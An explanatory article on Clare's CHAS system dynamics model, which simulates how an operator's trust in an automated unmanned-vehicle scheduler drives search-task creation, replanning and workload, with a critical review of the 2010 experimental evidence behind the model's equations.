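# System dynamics models of operator trust and replanning in unmanned-vehicle scheduling

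## The scheduling job and the elements of a system dynamics model

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle that travels with nobody on board. Running one has typically taken several people. As the vehicles became better at steering themselves, researchers began to study teams of vehicles supervised by one person, the operator. A program called the automated scheduler proposes which vehicle should do which task and when. The operator accepts, changes or rejects these schedules but does not steer the vehicles.

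An operator who distrusts the scheduler may spend much of the mission reworking its plans, while one who trusts it too much may accept bad plans. An operator with too many other duties may have no attention left to judge the plans. Trust, expectations and workload change during a mission and affect one another, so a single average for any of them hides how it varies. System dynamics is a simulation method that represents a system as stocks, flows, delays and feedback loops, and it can track such quantities minute by minute. Clare (2013) used it to build the Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling (CHAS) model in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis from MIT's Humans and Automation Laboratory.

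### One operator, four vehicles

CHAS describes one system, OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for UVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance, where UV stands for unmanned vehicle). OPS-USERS runs as a computer simulation, though its displays have also controlled small real aircraft and ground vehicles. The operator has a fixed-wing drone, a helicopter drone, a boat that can only search water, and a second fixed-wing drone that carries missiles. An earlier master's thesis on the same system, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010), gives cruising speeds of 25 for the boat, 75 for the two unarmed aircraft and 100 for the armed one, in the simulation's own units.

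The three unarmed vehicles search a map for ten hidden targets, which move at about 5 percent of the armed drone's cruising speed. When a vehicle finds one, the operator gets an alert, looks at the sensor information, labels the target hostile, unknown or friendly, and gives it a priority. The vehicles then track hostile targets until the armed drone destroys them, which it may do only with the operator's approval. Identification and weapon approval are the two jobs the automation cannot do.

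Meanwhile chat messages come in from a simulated command center. Some are questions, some carry intelligence about unknown targets, and some are rules of engagement, which are orders that set the current priorities. Each person in the 2010 experiment flew two 20-minute missions, and in one of them the orders changed every five minutes. The first orders were to cover as much ground as possible and destroy nothing. Later orders gave priority to the southern half of the map, then to closely tracking every target found, then to destroying all hostiles. Sensors and vehicles never failed in these simulated missions, as they do in real ones. *Mixed-Initiative Strategies for Real-time Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) reported outdoor flight tests of a collaborative scheduling system that provided insight into vehicle failures and an uncertain environment.

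The operator cannot command individual vehicles, take over manually or leave the scheduler to run by itself. The scheduler cannot implement a new plan until the operator approves it. Clare calls this goal-based control.

### How the scheduler divides the work

Assigning several dissimilar vehicles to many tasks, each with its own place and time limits, is an NP-hard problem, so a scheduler is unlikely to find the best possible schedule in the few seconds it has. OPS-USERS instead finds a good schedule quickly, using the consensus-based bundle algorithm, a kind of auction that Choi, Brunet and How (2009) designed in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*.

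Each vehicle bids on the tasks it wants, collects them into a bundle to carry out one after another, and shares its bids with its neighbors. When two vehicles claim the same task, they compare bids until only one of them holds it, so the team reaches agreement without a central auctioneer. The method suits tasks that need only one vehicle each, according to the manual page for *CBBA* in the simulation package space-simulator.

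Each vehicle computes its own part of the plan, so the team does not depend on a central computer that could fail. However, the schedules are somewhat worse than the best possible, and the team's behavior can be hard to predict. A separate local search routine guides the vehicles as they look for targets, but it is shortsighted and can leave remote parts of the map unvisited for a long time. This is the main area where a human can help.

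Two extensions that came after the OPS-USERS experiments bear on the operator's role. *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation*, by Buckman, How and Choi, describes a way for a team to add new tasks without reallocating all the old ones. Guillet, Grand and Lesire let one agent bid on behalf of others, so that control can range from fully decentralized to fully human.

### One replanning decision, step by step

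Suppose the scheduler finds a better plan while the operator is reading a chat message. The scheduler scores each plan with an objective function, a weighted sum of the things a plan is supposed to achieve. A plot on the map display shows the current plan's score in blue and the new plan's predicted score in red. Once the new plan scores at least 5 percent higher, the Replan button turns green and flashes, and the operator hears an alert.

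The operator may ignore the alert and may press the button at any time. The operator can also create a search task, which orders a vehicle to search a chosen place. No vehicle will start the task until a new schedule includes it, so the system then displays a message encouraging the operator to replan.

Pressing the button opens a second display, the Schedule Comparison Tool, which draws three schedules as shapes side by side. The gray shape is the current schedule, the green one is the scheduler's proposal, and the blue one is a working copy of the proposal that the operator can alter. A grid on each shape shows an estimate of how much of the map the vehicles would search, and a ladder under it shows the share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks that the schedule includes.

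If a task the operator cares about is missing from the schedule, the operator can run a what-if query by dragging it into the large triangle in the middle. The scheduler tries to build a plan that includes the task, and the result becomes the new working schedule, so the operator immediately sees whether the change would reduce the area searched or displace other tasks. Sometimes the attempt fails because the team has too few vehicles or too little time. Participants in 2010 wanted the display to show why, and Clare recommended adding that.

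The operator then either accepts the working schedule or cancels and keeps the old one. If the operator accepts, the scheduler sends the vehicles a prioritized task list, and the vehicles divide the tasks among themselves.

The 5 percent in the alert is measured by the scheduler's criteria, so an operator whose orders have just changed may find that a "better" plan serves a goal that no longer matters. Some versions of the Schedule Comparison Tool therefore had a panel of five plan priorities: area coverage, search and loiter tasks, target tracking, hostile destruction and fuel efficiency. Each priority had a weight of 1.0 in the objective function when switched on and 0.05 when switched off, except for hostile destruction, which dropped to zero so that the scheduler would never plan a strike the operator had ruled out.

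All told, the operator has four kinds of intervention, that is, actions that change what the vehicles would do under the scheduler alone:

- creating a search task
- replanning, which means asking for a new schedule and deciding whether to accept it
- changing the objective function through the plan priorities
- making a what-if assignment, which tries to force one task into the schedule

In the 2010 experiment, not all 30 participants had all four interventions. Ten had no priorities panel, ten could pick one priority at a time, and ten could pick any combination. The interventions could also conflict, since giving area coverage high priority made the vehicles ignore the operator's search tasks and follow their own search routine. Of the four interventions, CHAS includes only search tasks and replans.

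### Trust and utilization

Clare follows a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent in OPS-USERS is the scheduler. In the model, trust is a number between 0 and 100 percent.

Overtrust and undertrust are mismatches between that attitude and what the scheduler can do, so no level of trust is too high or too low by itself. Trust of 70 percent might suit a scheduler that plans searches well but be far too high for one that keeps missing half the map. Overtrust comes with automation bias, in which people stop looking for evidence that a proposed plan is wrong. An operator with too little trust may spend too long replanning and adjusting schedules. Trust also has inertia. A single error may not lower it right away, and it can take a long time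 to recover after a severe failure.

In many earlier studies of trust in automation, participants could turn the automation off and do the job by hand, so their choice between manual and automatic control showed how much they relied on it. Operators cannot turn off the automation in OPS-USERS, so their trust can be inferred only from when and how they intervene, which is a noisier signal. In the 2010 missions, the command center sometimes told operators by chat to create search tasks in a particular quadrant, so some of the search tasks they created had little to do with trust.

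Clare measures workload by utilization, the operator's busy time divided by the total mission time. An operator is busy while creating search tasks, identifying targets, approving weapon launches, using the chat box or working in the Schedule Comparison Tool. Someone who spends 540 seconds of a 1,200-second mission on these activities has a utilization of 45 percent. That is typical of the 2010 experiment, in which the average utilization for each combination of mission and interface was between 38.5 and 45.8 percent.

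Utilization is easy to compute from the simulation's log and needs no questionnaire, but Clare calls the assumptions behind it "dubious." It counts all busy time equally, so a minute spent weighing two schedules under time pressure adds as much as a minute spent typing a routine reply. It also leaves out monitoring, so an operator who watches the map for five minutes to work out which corner the vehicles have neglected scores the same as one who is daydreaming. This omission matters especially in a study of trust, because operators learn whether the scheduler deserves trust by watching the map.

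### Stocks, flows and delays

Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, developed system dynamics and described it in a 1961 book. The method was first called Industrial Dynamics and drew on feedback control and the mathematics of nonlinear systems (Wang and Kosowski, 2019, *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations*). Clare relies mainly on John Sterman's 2000 textbook for the method. People have used it to study business, economics, logistics and the spread of disease. In a 2002 study closer to the operator's situation, Jenny Rudolph and Nelson Repenning used it to examine how accumulating interruptions can overwhelm people under stress. Repenning later sat on Clare's thesis committee.

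A stock is a quantity that accumulates, like water in a bath. A flow is the rate at which it fills or drains. In symbols:

Stock(t) = Stock(t₀) + ∫ [inflow(s) − outflow(s)] ds, with s running from t₀ to t

A stock changes gradually even when its flows change suddenly, which makes it a natural way to represent a belief or an attitude.

Take an operator who believes that the vehicles are searching 100 cells of the map per minute. At time zero the true rate falls to 40 and stays there. The belief is a stock, and a simple rule for its flow is to close the gap at a speed set by a time constant, say 60 seconds:

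change in belief per second = (true rate − belief) / 60

At first the gap is 60 cells per minute, so the belief falls at a rate of 60/60 = 1 per second. A computer calculates this in small steps. With 10-second steps, the belief first falls from 100 to 90. The gap is now 50, so the next step subtracts 10 × 50/60 = 8.3 and leaves 81.7, and the third step leaves 74.7. Each drop is smaller than the last because the gap is shrinking. The belief has closed about 63 percent of the initial gap after one time constant, about 86 percent after two, and 95 percent after three.

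The step size makes some difference. Six steps of 10 seconds put the belief at 60.1 after a minute, while the exact answer is 62.1. Modelers therefore rerun a simulation with shorter steps to check that the results barely change.

This rule is first-order smoothing. The belief changes fastest immediately after the world changes, which seems wrong for perception. Third-order smoothing passes the signal through three such stages in sequence, each with a third of the delay. The table compares the two for the same fall from 100 to 40.

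| Seconds after the drop | Belief, first-order | Belief, third-order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| 60 | 62.1 | 65.4 |
| 120 | 48.1 | 43.7 |
| 180 | 43.0 | 40.4 |

Under the third-order rule, the operator notices almost nothing for ten seconds and then notices the change fairly quickly. The rule also smooths out brief fluctuations, much as a person might ignore a few slow seconds. Clare uses third-order smoothing for the operator's perception of the search rate and first-order smoothing for expectations and trust.

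### Loops, and what lies outside them

A modeler draws the influences between quantities as arrows, each with a sign. A plus means that a rise in the first quantity pushes the second up, and a minus means that it pushes the second down. A chain of arrows that returns to its starting point is a feedback loop. A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, meaning it opposes a change, and a loop with an even number is reinforcing, meaning it amplifies one.

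The belief in the example is part of a feedback loop. A higher belief lowers the difference "true rate minus belief" (minus), a lower difference lowers the flow (plus), and a lower flow makes the belief lower than it would otherwise be (plus). The single minus sign makes the loop balancing, so the belief settles at the true rate.

Overload creates a reinforcing loop. Beyond some point, more workload makes the operator's interventions less useful (minus). More useful interventions speed up the search (plus), a faster search raises trust (plus), higher trust leads to fewer interventions (minus), and more interventions add to the workload (plus). The two minus signs cancel, so the loop amplifies any change. An overloaded operator intervenes badly, sees the search slow down, loses trust and intervenes more, which adds to the workload. The same loop can also reduce overload, because it amplifies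 a drop in workload as well as a rise.

Variables in a system dynamics model are either endogenous, meaning the model calculates them, or exogenous, meaning the modeler supplies them. In the example, the belief is endogenous, while the true search rate, the 60-second time constant and the starting belief of 100 are exogenous. Because the true search rate is exogenous, the example does not explain why the search slowed. If the operator reacted to the slowdown by creating search tasks and the vehicles then sped up, the true rate would also become endogenous, and a second feedback loop would run through the vehicles. CHAS includes that loop, but it still takes the operator's initial trust and the workload from identifying targets and answering messages as inputs.

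### Why simulate an operator

Researchers usually test whether a new display or training method helps by trying it on people, which is slow. To compare three versions of the priorities panel, Clare needed 30 participants, each of whom completed a tutorial, a 15-minute practice session and a quiz before flying two missions. The missions alone took 20 hours in total. The three versions did not differ significantly in area covered or operator utilization.

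With a simulated operator, a designer can try many variations, such as a faster scheduler or a lower starting level of trust, and save human trials for the ones that look promising. Other simulation methods also allow this, such as discrete event simulation, which treats the operator as a server working through a queue of tasks. Clare argues for system dynamics because it handles nonlinear responses and delays, and can include a qualitative quantity like trust alongside a measured one like search speed.

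Sterman divides the work into five stages: state the problem, form a dynamic hypothesis (a theory of how the feedback structure produces the observed behavior), write it as equations, test the model, and use it to evaluate changes. People are needed again at the testing stage, and often before it, because many of the exogenous numbers come from fitting the model to human data. Clare concedes that CHAS would be hard to tune to a revolutionary system that does not exist yet. The method suits changes to a system that already has a record of human use.

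Military planners also have reason to be interested because, as Wang and Kosowski of Australia's defence science organisation point out, combat simulations represent vehicles in great detail but represent the people who supervise them poorly. Wang and Kosowski rebuilt CHAS from its published description and got similar outputs from the same inputs. This is good evidence that the equations are complete and that other people can run them, but it doesn't show whether real operators behave as the equations predict.

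## Finding a hypothesis about trust in mission records

CHAS began with the records of the 2010 experiment. The experiment's 30 participants were mostly MIT students, 21 men and 9 women with an average age of 21, and only one had military experience. Clare paid them $10 an hour and offered a $100 gift card to the best performer. Each participant flew two 20-minute missions, for a total of 60. Half of the missions had the changing orders, and the other half had a single order throughout, which was to track every target found and destroy the hostile ones.

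The three versions of the priorities panel had made no significant difference to area coverage, the share of the map's cells that a vehicle has visited at least once. Average coverage for each combination of mission and interface was between 59.5 and 64.3 percent, but the standard deviation within each combination was 8 to 14 points. Coverage therefore varied much more among operators using the same interface than it did between the interface averages. For his doctoral work, Clare went back to the records to find out what the better operators had done differently.

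### What operators did over twenty minutes

The simulation logged area coverage and targets found once a minute. Clare summarized the other measures in two-minute intervals, which gives ten points per mission for each. They were utilization, the number of replans, the number of search tasks created, the time spent on each replan, and how often operators made a what-if assignment or changed the objective function while replanning. System dynamics modelers call such time series reference modes, meaning the behavior that a model should reproduce.

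Average utilization fell from about 60 percent at the start of the mission to about 30 percent at the end. Nearly all of the drop came from prompted work, such as identifying targets and answering messages, which took 38.9 percent of operators' time in the first two minutes and 10.3 percent in the last two. By subtraction, the work operators chose themselves, mainly creating search tasks and replanning, took roughly 20 percent of their time at both ends of the mission. The fall in utilization is therefore weak evidence about whether operators were becoming more or less willing to leave the scheduler alone.

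Operators made a what-if assignment in 17 percent of replans at the start and in about 33 percent from the fifth minute on. They changed the objective function in about half of their replans, except between the fifth and tenth minutes, when the rate fell to about a quarter. With the interface that let them pick only one priority at a time, operators changed the objective function in 66.8 percent of replans, compared with 35.5 percent with the interface that let them pick any combination.

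Area coverage and targets found both rose quickly and then leveled off, because the vehicles had less ground left to search and fewer targets left to find.

### Sorting the missions by area coverage

To see what distinguished good missions from bad ones, Clare grouped all 60 by their final area coverage. Ward's method suggested three groups. It starts with every mission as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups. The k-means algorithm then placed each mission in the group with the nearest average, recalculated the averages, and repeated this until no mission moved. Since the grouping used only one number per mission, it amounts to ranking the missions and cutting the list in two places.

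The result was 11 high-performing missions, 26 low-performing ones and 23 in the middle. Clare compared the high and low groups and left out the middle one.

| Measure | High performers compared with low performers | F statistic | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search tasks created | more | F(1,35) = 18.697 | < 0.001 |
| Replans | more | F(1,35) = 10.485 | 0.003 |
| Time spent on each replan | less | F(1,27) = 5.910 | 0.022 |
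| Probability of a what-if assignment | no significant difference | F(1,27) = 3.799 | 0.062 |
| Utilization | no significant difference | F(1,35) = 2.472 | about 0.125 |
| Probability of changing the objective function | no significant difference | F(1,27) = 0.096 | 0.759 |

The F statistic compares the variation between the groups with the variation within them, so a larger value means a clearer separation. The p-value is the probability of a separation at least that clear if the groups did not really differ, and Clare counted values below 0.05 as significant.

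High performers intervened more often without being significantly busier, partly because they decided faster. Clare later set the time for one replan in the model at 4.5 seconds for high performers and 7.7 seconds for low performers.

In a regression in Clare's 2010 thesis, area coverage rose with the total number of objective function changes but fell with the number of changes per replan. For a given total, fewer changes per replan means more replans, so this regression also links higher coverage to frequent, brief replanning. It used the same missions, however, so it is not independent support.

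Clare also sorted the missions by targets found, which gave 14 high performers and 13 low performers. These groups did not differ significantly on any of the five measures of operator action, so he concentrated on area coverage. He also chose coverage because it varies continuously, operators can see it on the map as the vehicles clear away a shaded overlay, and earlier experiments had shown that a human can improve it. The differences it produced are somewhat less convincing because they were part of his reason for choosing it.

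"High performance" here also means only high coverage. The 11 high-coverage missions did not find significantly more targets than the 26 low-coverage ones (p = 0.587), although finding targets is the main reason to search. In the missions with changing orders, coverage was the top priority only for the first five minutes. An operator who followed later orders to keep the vehicles close to known targets could therefore have been classed as a low performer.

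Two features of the tests make the p-values look better than they should. One is the number of comparisons. Five measures of operator action and two ways of sorting the missions give ten comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction requires each p-value to be below 0.005. The results for search tasks and replans meet this threshold, but the result for time spent on each replan does not. Clare warned of this problem in a 2010 thesis, noting that about two of its roughly 36 tests were likely to be false positives.

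The tests also treat the 37 missions as if 37 different people had flown them. With only 30 participants, at least seven people must have contributed both of their missions. Two missions by the same person tend to be similar, so the comparison has less independent evidence than it would with 37 different people.

### A satisfaction rating in place of trust

The experiment did not measure trust, so Clare used participants' satisfaction with the scheduler's plans as a stand-in. After each mission, participants filled in a short survey that included the question "How satisfied were you with the plans created by the Automated Planner?" Clare scored the five possible answers from 1 to 5: very unsatisfied, unsatisfied, satisfied, very satisfied and extremely satisfied. He used this rating because the definition of trust he follows ties it to whether the scheduler helps operators reach their goals.

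High performers gave lower satisfaction ratings than low performers (Z = -2.677, p = 0.007 in a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the ratings in two groups). Operators who were less satisfied with the scheduler's plans also tended to create more search tasks. The correlation across the missions was -0.394 (p = 0.002), so the two measures share only about 16 percent of their variation.

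The rating is a crude measure. It has three favorable answers, two unfavorable ones and no neutral option, and nobody chose the top answer. The question also came after one about how well participants thought they had performed, and that self-assessment may have influenced their answers.

Satisfaction can also differ from trust. An operator might be unhappy with the scheduler's searches but trust it completely to track targets, and a single rating cannot show this. The question was about plans, but a separate search routine left remote corners of the map unvisited. Participants probably did not know which part of the automation caused this.

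The participants' written comments suggest that some low ratings came from confusion. Just over half wrote that they wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves because they disagreed with the scheduler's choices. One complained that the scheduler left tasks unassigned while vehicles seemed to be idle. But the scheduler may have been allowing for fuel or speed limits the participants did not know about. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, a 2012 journal article on the same experiment, Clare, Cummings and colleagues concluded that trust fell when plans did not seem logical to the operator, whatever the plans' actual quality. The survey had no question about trust, so that conclusion depends on the comments.

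### The hypothesis

From these results, Clare formed the dynamic hypothesis that high performers adjusted to an appropriate level of trust in the scheduler earlier in the mission than low performers did.

Judging whether trust was "appropriate" requires evidence from outside these 60 missions. Earlier work on OPS-USERS had shown that either a centralized search algorithm or a human helper could improve its automated search, so anyone who trusted the search completely trusted it too much. Clare thought high performers had noticed this weakness, which lowered their trust ratings and led them to create more search tasks and replan more often.

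Clare compared this with anchoring and adjustment, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People who estimate a number often start from an initial value, the anchor, and adjust it too little. If trust works the same way, operators could perform better with training that gives them a more accurate initial level of trust, or with better feedback during the mission that helps them correct it faster.

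### How well the records support it

The records contain no direct evidence that high performers adjusted sooner, because participants gave only one rating per mission, at the end. The logs of their actions allow an indirect check. If low performers were slower to see the scheduler's weaknesses, they should have intervened much less than high performers early on and then partly caught up.

Clare tested whether the gap changed over time and found no significant change for search tasks (p = 0.236), replans (p = 0.140) or the time spent on each replan (p = 0.775). With only 11 missions in the high group, the test could easily have missed a modest change. Even so, the results are more consistent with operators starting at different levels of trust than with operators adjusting their trust at different speeds. When Clare later fitted the model to the same missions, the two groups' fitted trust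 levels were also far apart from the start.

The link between satisfaction and performance is weaker across all the missions than between the two groups. Choosing groups by their outcome and leaving out the middle makes a link look stronger than it is, though it does not create one. When Clare compared area coverage across the four ratings participants had used, the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.064, 59 missions). That test (Kruskal-Wallis) ignores the order of the ratings, so a test for a steady trend from 1 to 4 might have been more sensitive. I think the link is plausible but not established.

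The correlation between satisfaction and search tasks also does not show which one caused the other. Low trust may have led operators to create more search tasks, as Clare proposed, but creating many search tasks could also lower satisfaction. The vehicles could not always carry out every task, so an operator who created more would see more go unassigned and might blame the scheduler.

A third factor could also explain both. Someone who is quick with the interface and critical by temperament might create many search tasks, cover more of the map and give low ratings, even if trust played no part. Background did seem to matter, since area coverage in the 2010 regression fell by 6.7 percentage points with each step from undergraduate to master's student to doctoral student. That regression did not include satisfaction as a candidate predictor, so it cannot show whether satisfaction still mattered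 after accounting for background.

Operators whose missions had low coverage gave the higher ratings, which counts against the rival explanation that operators simply blamed the scheduler for missions that went badly. I find this the best evidence for the hypothesis, because ordinary disappointment would have produced the opposite pattern.

### Data that would have tested it better

Some improvements needed no new experiment. In the missions with changing orders, the command center prompted operators to create search tasks at 300 and 725 seconds, so an analyst could have separated these tasks from those that operators created on their own initiative. An analysis of all 60 missions could also have accounted for each person flying twice and for differences in interface and orders.

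To tell whether an operator's trust fell before or after the extra search tasks came, researchers needed to ask about trust during the mission, separately from satisfaction. An earlier fall in trust would support Clare's account, while a later one would favor the explanation based on unassigned tasks. A later OPS-USERS experiment collected trust ratings during missions.

Clare formed the hypothesis by looking at the records of these missions, so even perfect records of them could not have confirmed it. A test needs new operators, and it should deliberately change their trust. For example, an experimenter could randomly assign some operators to read criticisms of the scheduler before the mission and others to read praise, then compare how often they intervene and how much of the map their vehicles cover.

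## How trust drives replanning and workload in the model

Clare turned his hypothesis into equations that run from the search to trust and back to the search. The simulated operator compares a delayed impression of how fast the vehicles are covering new ground with the rate expected of them. The shortfall, as a fraction of the expected rate, is the perceived performance gap. A wider gap makes the scheduler seem less capable, and trust gradually moves toward that perceived capability. With the values for the 2010 missions, trust moves toward 83 percent when there is no gap and toward 30 percent when the search runs 20 percent below expectations.

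Trust then affects the search. An operator with lower trust creates more search tasks and replans more often. The search tasks change how fast the vehicles cover the map, and both kinds of intervention increase the operator's workload.

### Trust sets the rate of search tasks

The search task rate is the number of search tasks the operator creates in two minutes. In CHAS it depends only on trust:

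search task rate = minimum + (maximum − minimum) / (1 + e^x), where x = 4 × slope × (trust − midpoint)

This is a logistic curve, an S shape that levels off at both ends, and it falls as trust rises. Its minimum is 1.9 search tasks per two minutes and its maximum is 8. The midpoint, halfway between them, is at 25 percent trust. The slope parameter, which sets how steep the curve is there, is 2. Trust enters the formula as a fraction, so 25 percent is 0.25.

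| Trust | Search tasks per two minutes |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 7.3 |
| 25% | 5.0 |
| 50% | 2.6 |
| 75% | 2.0 |
| 100% | 1.9 |

Most of the change in search task creation happens at low trust. A fall in trust from 100 to 50 percent adds 0.7 search tasks per two minutes, while a fall from 50 percent to zero adds 4.6. An operator with complete trust still creates about 19 search tasks in a 20-minute mission.

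Clare took the logistic shape from earlier research on how people choose between manual and automatic control, and set its parameters using the satisfaction ratings from 2010. The ratings ran from 1 to 5, and he divided each by 5 to get a trust score, so a 1 became 20 percent and a 4, the highest rating anyone gave, became 80 percent. When he plotted the average search task rate for each rating, it dropped sharply at first and flattened out at higher ratings, as the curve does.

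The evidence for the exact numbers is thin. The curve has four parameters but is based on only four group averages, one for each rating from 1 to 4. None of these averages is below 20 percent trust, where the curve gives its highest rates. Dividing the ratings by 5 is also arbitrary. If a 1 meant no trust and a 5 meant complete trust, the same four ratings would become 0, 25, 50 and 75 percent, and the curve's midpoint would move from 25 percent to about 6 percent.

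### Replans follow search tasks

The equation for replanning is a single multiplication:

replan rate = search task rate × replans per search task

The multiplier is 1.1 for all missions together, 1.2 for the low performers and 0.9 for the high performers. The equation has some basis in how OPS-USERS works, because no vehicle starts a new search task until a new schedule includes that task. In the 2010 records the two rates had a correlation of 0.567, so they shared about a third of their variation.

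The model therefore has no separate decision rule for replanning. A real operator might replan because the Replan button has turned green, the command center has changed its orders, or a vehicle seems idle. The simulated operator replans more often only when it creates more search tasks, which it does only when trust falls. This is probably one reason the model fits the recorded replan rates poorly.

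Replans also take up the operator's time in the model without affecting the search, because only search tasks affect how fast the vehicles cover ground. When Clare set the number of replans per search task extremely low, the simulated operator became slightly less busy and the search continued as before. In the real system, the new search tasks would not have been done. He lists a better model of replanning as future work.

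An earlier version of CHAS had a more elaborate rule. It contained a stock called the desire to make a schedule change, which grew while the search was running below expectations. When the stock passed a threshold, the operator intervened and the stock fell back to zero. Clare removed this module because nobody could measure such a desire and because, without it, the model fit area coverage and utilization equally well and fit search tasks and replans better. The change also cut 12 parameters, although the trust curve then added four. The old rule would not have solved the problem described above, because it also responded to the performance gap and not to the scheduler's alerts.

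### What the interventions are worth

Human value added is the search speed that the team gains or loses through the operator's interventions. Clare estimated it with a small test model that had a map of 4,150 cells and a search speed but no operator. He adjusted the speed until the simulated coverage matched that of the low performers, then did the same for the high performers and for all missions together. He subtracted his estimate of the scheduler's speed when working alone, 2.9 cells per second, from each result.

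The last column below shows how much of the map the vehicles would cover in 20 minutes at each speed. Coverage grows more slowly than speed because vehicles spend more and more of their time crossing ground they have already searched.

| Missions | Search tasks per two minutes | Fitted speed (cells per second) | Human value added | Map covered in 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low performers | 2.38 | 2.4 | −0.5 | 50% |
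| Scheduler alone | | 2.9 | 0 | 57% |
| All missions | 2.90 | 3.6 | +0.7 | 65% |
| High performers | 4.42 | 4.9 | +2.0 | 76% |

By this estimate, the low performers did worse than the scheduler would have done alone, and the high performers increased its speed by more than two-thirds.

Clare drew a second logistic curve through these three points, this time running uphill:

effect of search tasks = −1 + 3 / (1 + e^y), where y = −2.4 × (search task rate − 2.85)

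Clare limited the result to between −1 and +2 cells per second so that the model would behave sensibly at the extremes. With a straight line, an operator who created very few search tasks could more than cancel out the scheduler's speed and make the searched area shrink, which is impossible. The curve crosses zero at about 2.6 search tasks per two minutes. Its values are close to the estimates for high performers (1.9 against an estimated 2.0) and for all missions (0.6 against 0.7), but for low performers it gives a smaller negative effect than estimated (−0.3 against −0.5).

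The left end of this curve is hard to justify. An operator who approved every plan promptly and created no search tasks would be leaving the search to the scheduler, so the value added should be zero, but the curve gives −1. The simulation never quite reaches that point, because even complete trust produces 1.9 search tasks per two minutes, but at that rate the operator still slows the vehicles from 2.9 to 2.2 cells per second. CHAS attributes the whole loss to creating too few search tasks. The low performers may have slowed the search in other ways, such as by delaying the vehicles through slow approval of new plans, or by following orders to track targets closely, which would have left fewer vehicles free to search.

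The three points are also weaker evidence than they look. One of them is the average of all missions, which includes the other two groups. Clare had sorted the missions by area coverage, so the groups were bound to have different fitted speeds. Across the missions, search tasks and coverage had a correlation of 0.446, which leaves about 80 percent of the variation in coverage unexplained and does not show that creating search tasks caused the better coverage.

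### How busy the operator is

Utilization in the model has two parts. The first is the nonscheduling task load, the prompted work of identifying targets, approving weapons and answering messages. The second is the time that the operator spends on search tasks and replans:

utilization = nonscheduling task load + (search tasks × 2.8 seconds + replans × seconds per replan) / 120 seconds

Clare capped the result at 100 percent because the formula could otherwise give an operator more than 120 seconds of work in two minutes. Clare called this cap "artificial."

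The nonscheduling load is an input that starts at 30 percent and falls in a straight line by 2.4 percentage points every two minutes, to 6 percent at the end of the mission. The line accounts for 72 percent of the variation in the two-minute averages, but it doesn't capture the busy start or a bump after ten minutes, when the command center allowed the destruction of hostile targets.

In the first two minutes of the average mission, trust starts at 88 percent, which gives 1.94 search tasks. At 1.1 replans per search task, the operator replans 2.13 times. The search tasks take 2.8 seconds each, or 5.4 seconds in total, and the replans take 6.5 seconds each, or 13.9 seconds in total. Together they take 19.3 seconds, or 16.1 percent of the two minutes. Adding the nonscheduling load halfway through the interval, 28.8 percent, gives a utilization of 44.9 percent.

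The same calculation for the other two groups, with trust held at its starting value, shows how high performers in the model can intervene more without being much busier.

| First two minutes | Low performers | All missions | High performers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting trust | 91% | 88% | 26% |
| Search tasks | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Replans | 2.3 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Seconds per replan | 7.7 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
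| Time on search tasks and replans | 23 s | 19 s | 33 s |
| Utilization | 48% | 45% | 56% |

High performers create two and a half times as many search tasks as low performers, yet they are only 8 points busier, because each replan takes them less time.

Real operators were busier than this at the start, at about 60 percent. The straight line accounts for roughly 10 of the 15 points of difference, because it gives 28.8 percent for an interval in which prompted work took 38.9 percent of the operators' time.

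The time per replan also stays fixed throughout the mission. An earlier version of the model included a learning curve, because Clare saw operators replan faster with practice. He dropped it because removing it improved the fit to search tasks and replans and left the fit to coverage unchanged, though it worsened the fit to utilization. Leaving it out may matter little, since the time per replan did not change significantly over the mission in his comparison of high- and low-coverage missions (p = 0.933).

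### The overload curve

Up to this point in the equations, a busier operator is no worse at the job. The last piece is a multiplier that shrinks human value added when utilization is high:

human value added = effect of search tasks × overload multiplier

| Utilization | Overload multiplier |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.05 |
| 70% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.70 |
| 85% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.05 |
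| 100% | 0 |

The multiplier is almost flat up to 70 percent. Earlier studies of people supervising automated systems had found that performance declines beyond that level. Clare set the multiplier to zero for a fully occupied operator because people under extreme stress tend to narrow their attention or freeze. He notes that the true value might be negative, since an overloaded operator may make mistakes that slow the vehicles down.

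Psychologists often draw the relation between stress and performance as an upside-down U, with performance rising with stress up to a point and then falling. This is the Yerkes-Dodson law, which goes back to a 1908 experiment that gave mice electric shocks of different strengths as they ran a maze. Critics doubt that the result carries over to other settings. Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, defend the law for work that people must finish within minutes or hours, and use it to explain how an accumulation of ordinary interruptions can end in catastrophe.

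In Rudolph and Repenning's model, unresolved interruptions accumulate in a stock, and a larger stock means more stress. On the rising side of the curve relating stress to performance, more stress makes people work faster, which drains the stock and forms a balancing loop. On the falling side, more stress makes them work more slowly, so the stock grows and adds to the stress, forming a reinforcing loop. Rudolph and Repenning split the curve into a positive and a negative effect so that each loop has its own path through the diagram. The split does not alter the mathematics, but it shows which loop dominates at any moment. With a single curve, the link from stress to performance has no fixed sign, so a loop through it cannot be classified as balancing or reinforcing.

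Clare follows this approach in CHAS, where the benefit comes from creating more search tasks and the harm comes from the overload multiplier. However, the benefit does not depend on stress or alertness. An operator with almost nothing to do gets the highest multiplier, 1.05, so the model cannot show a bored operator's lapses. Clare says he built it for missions with moderate to high workload.

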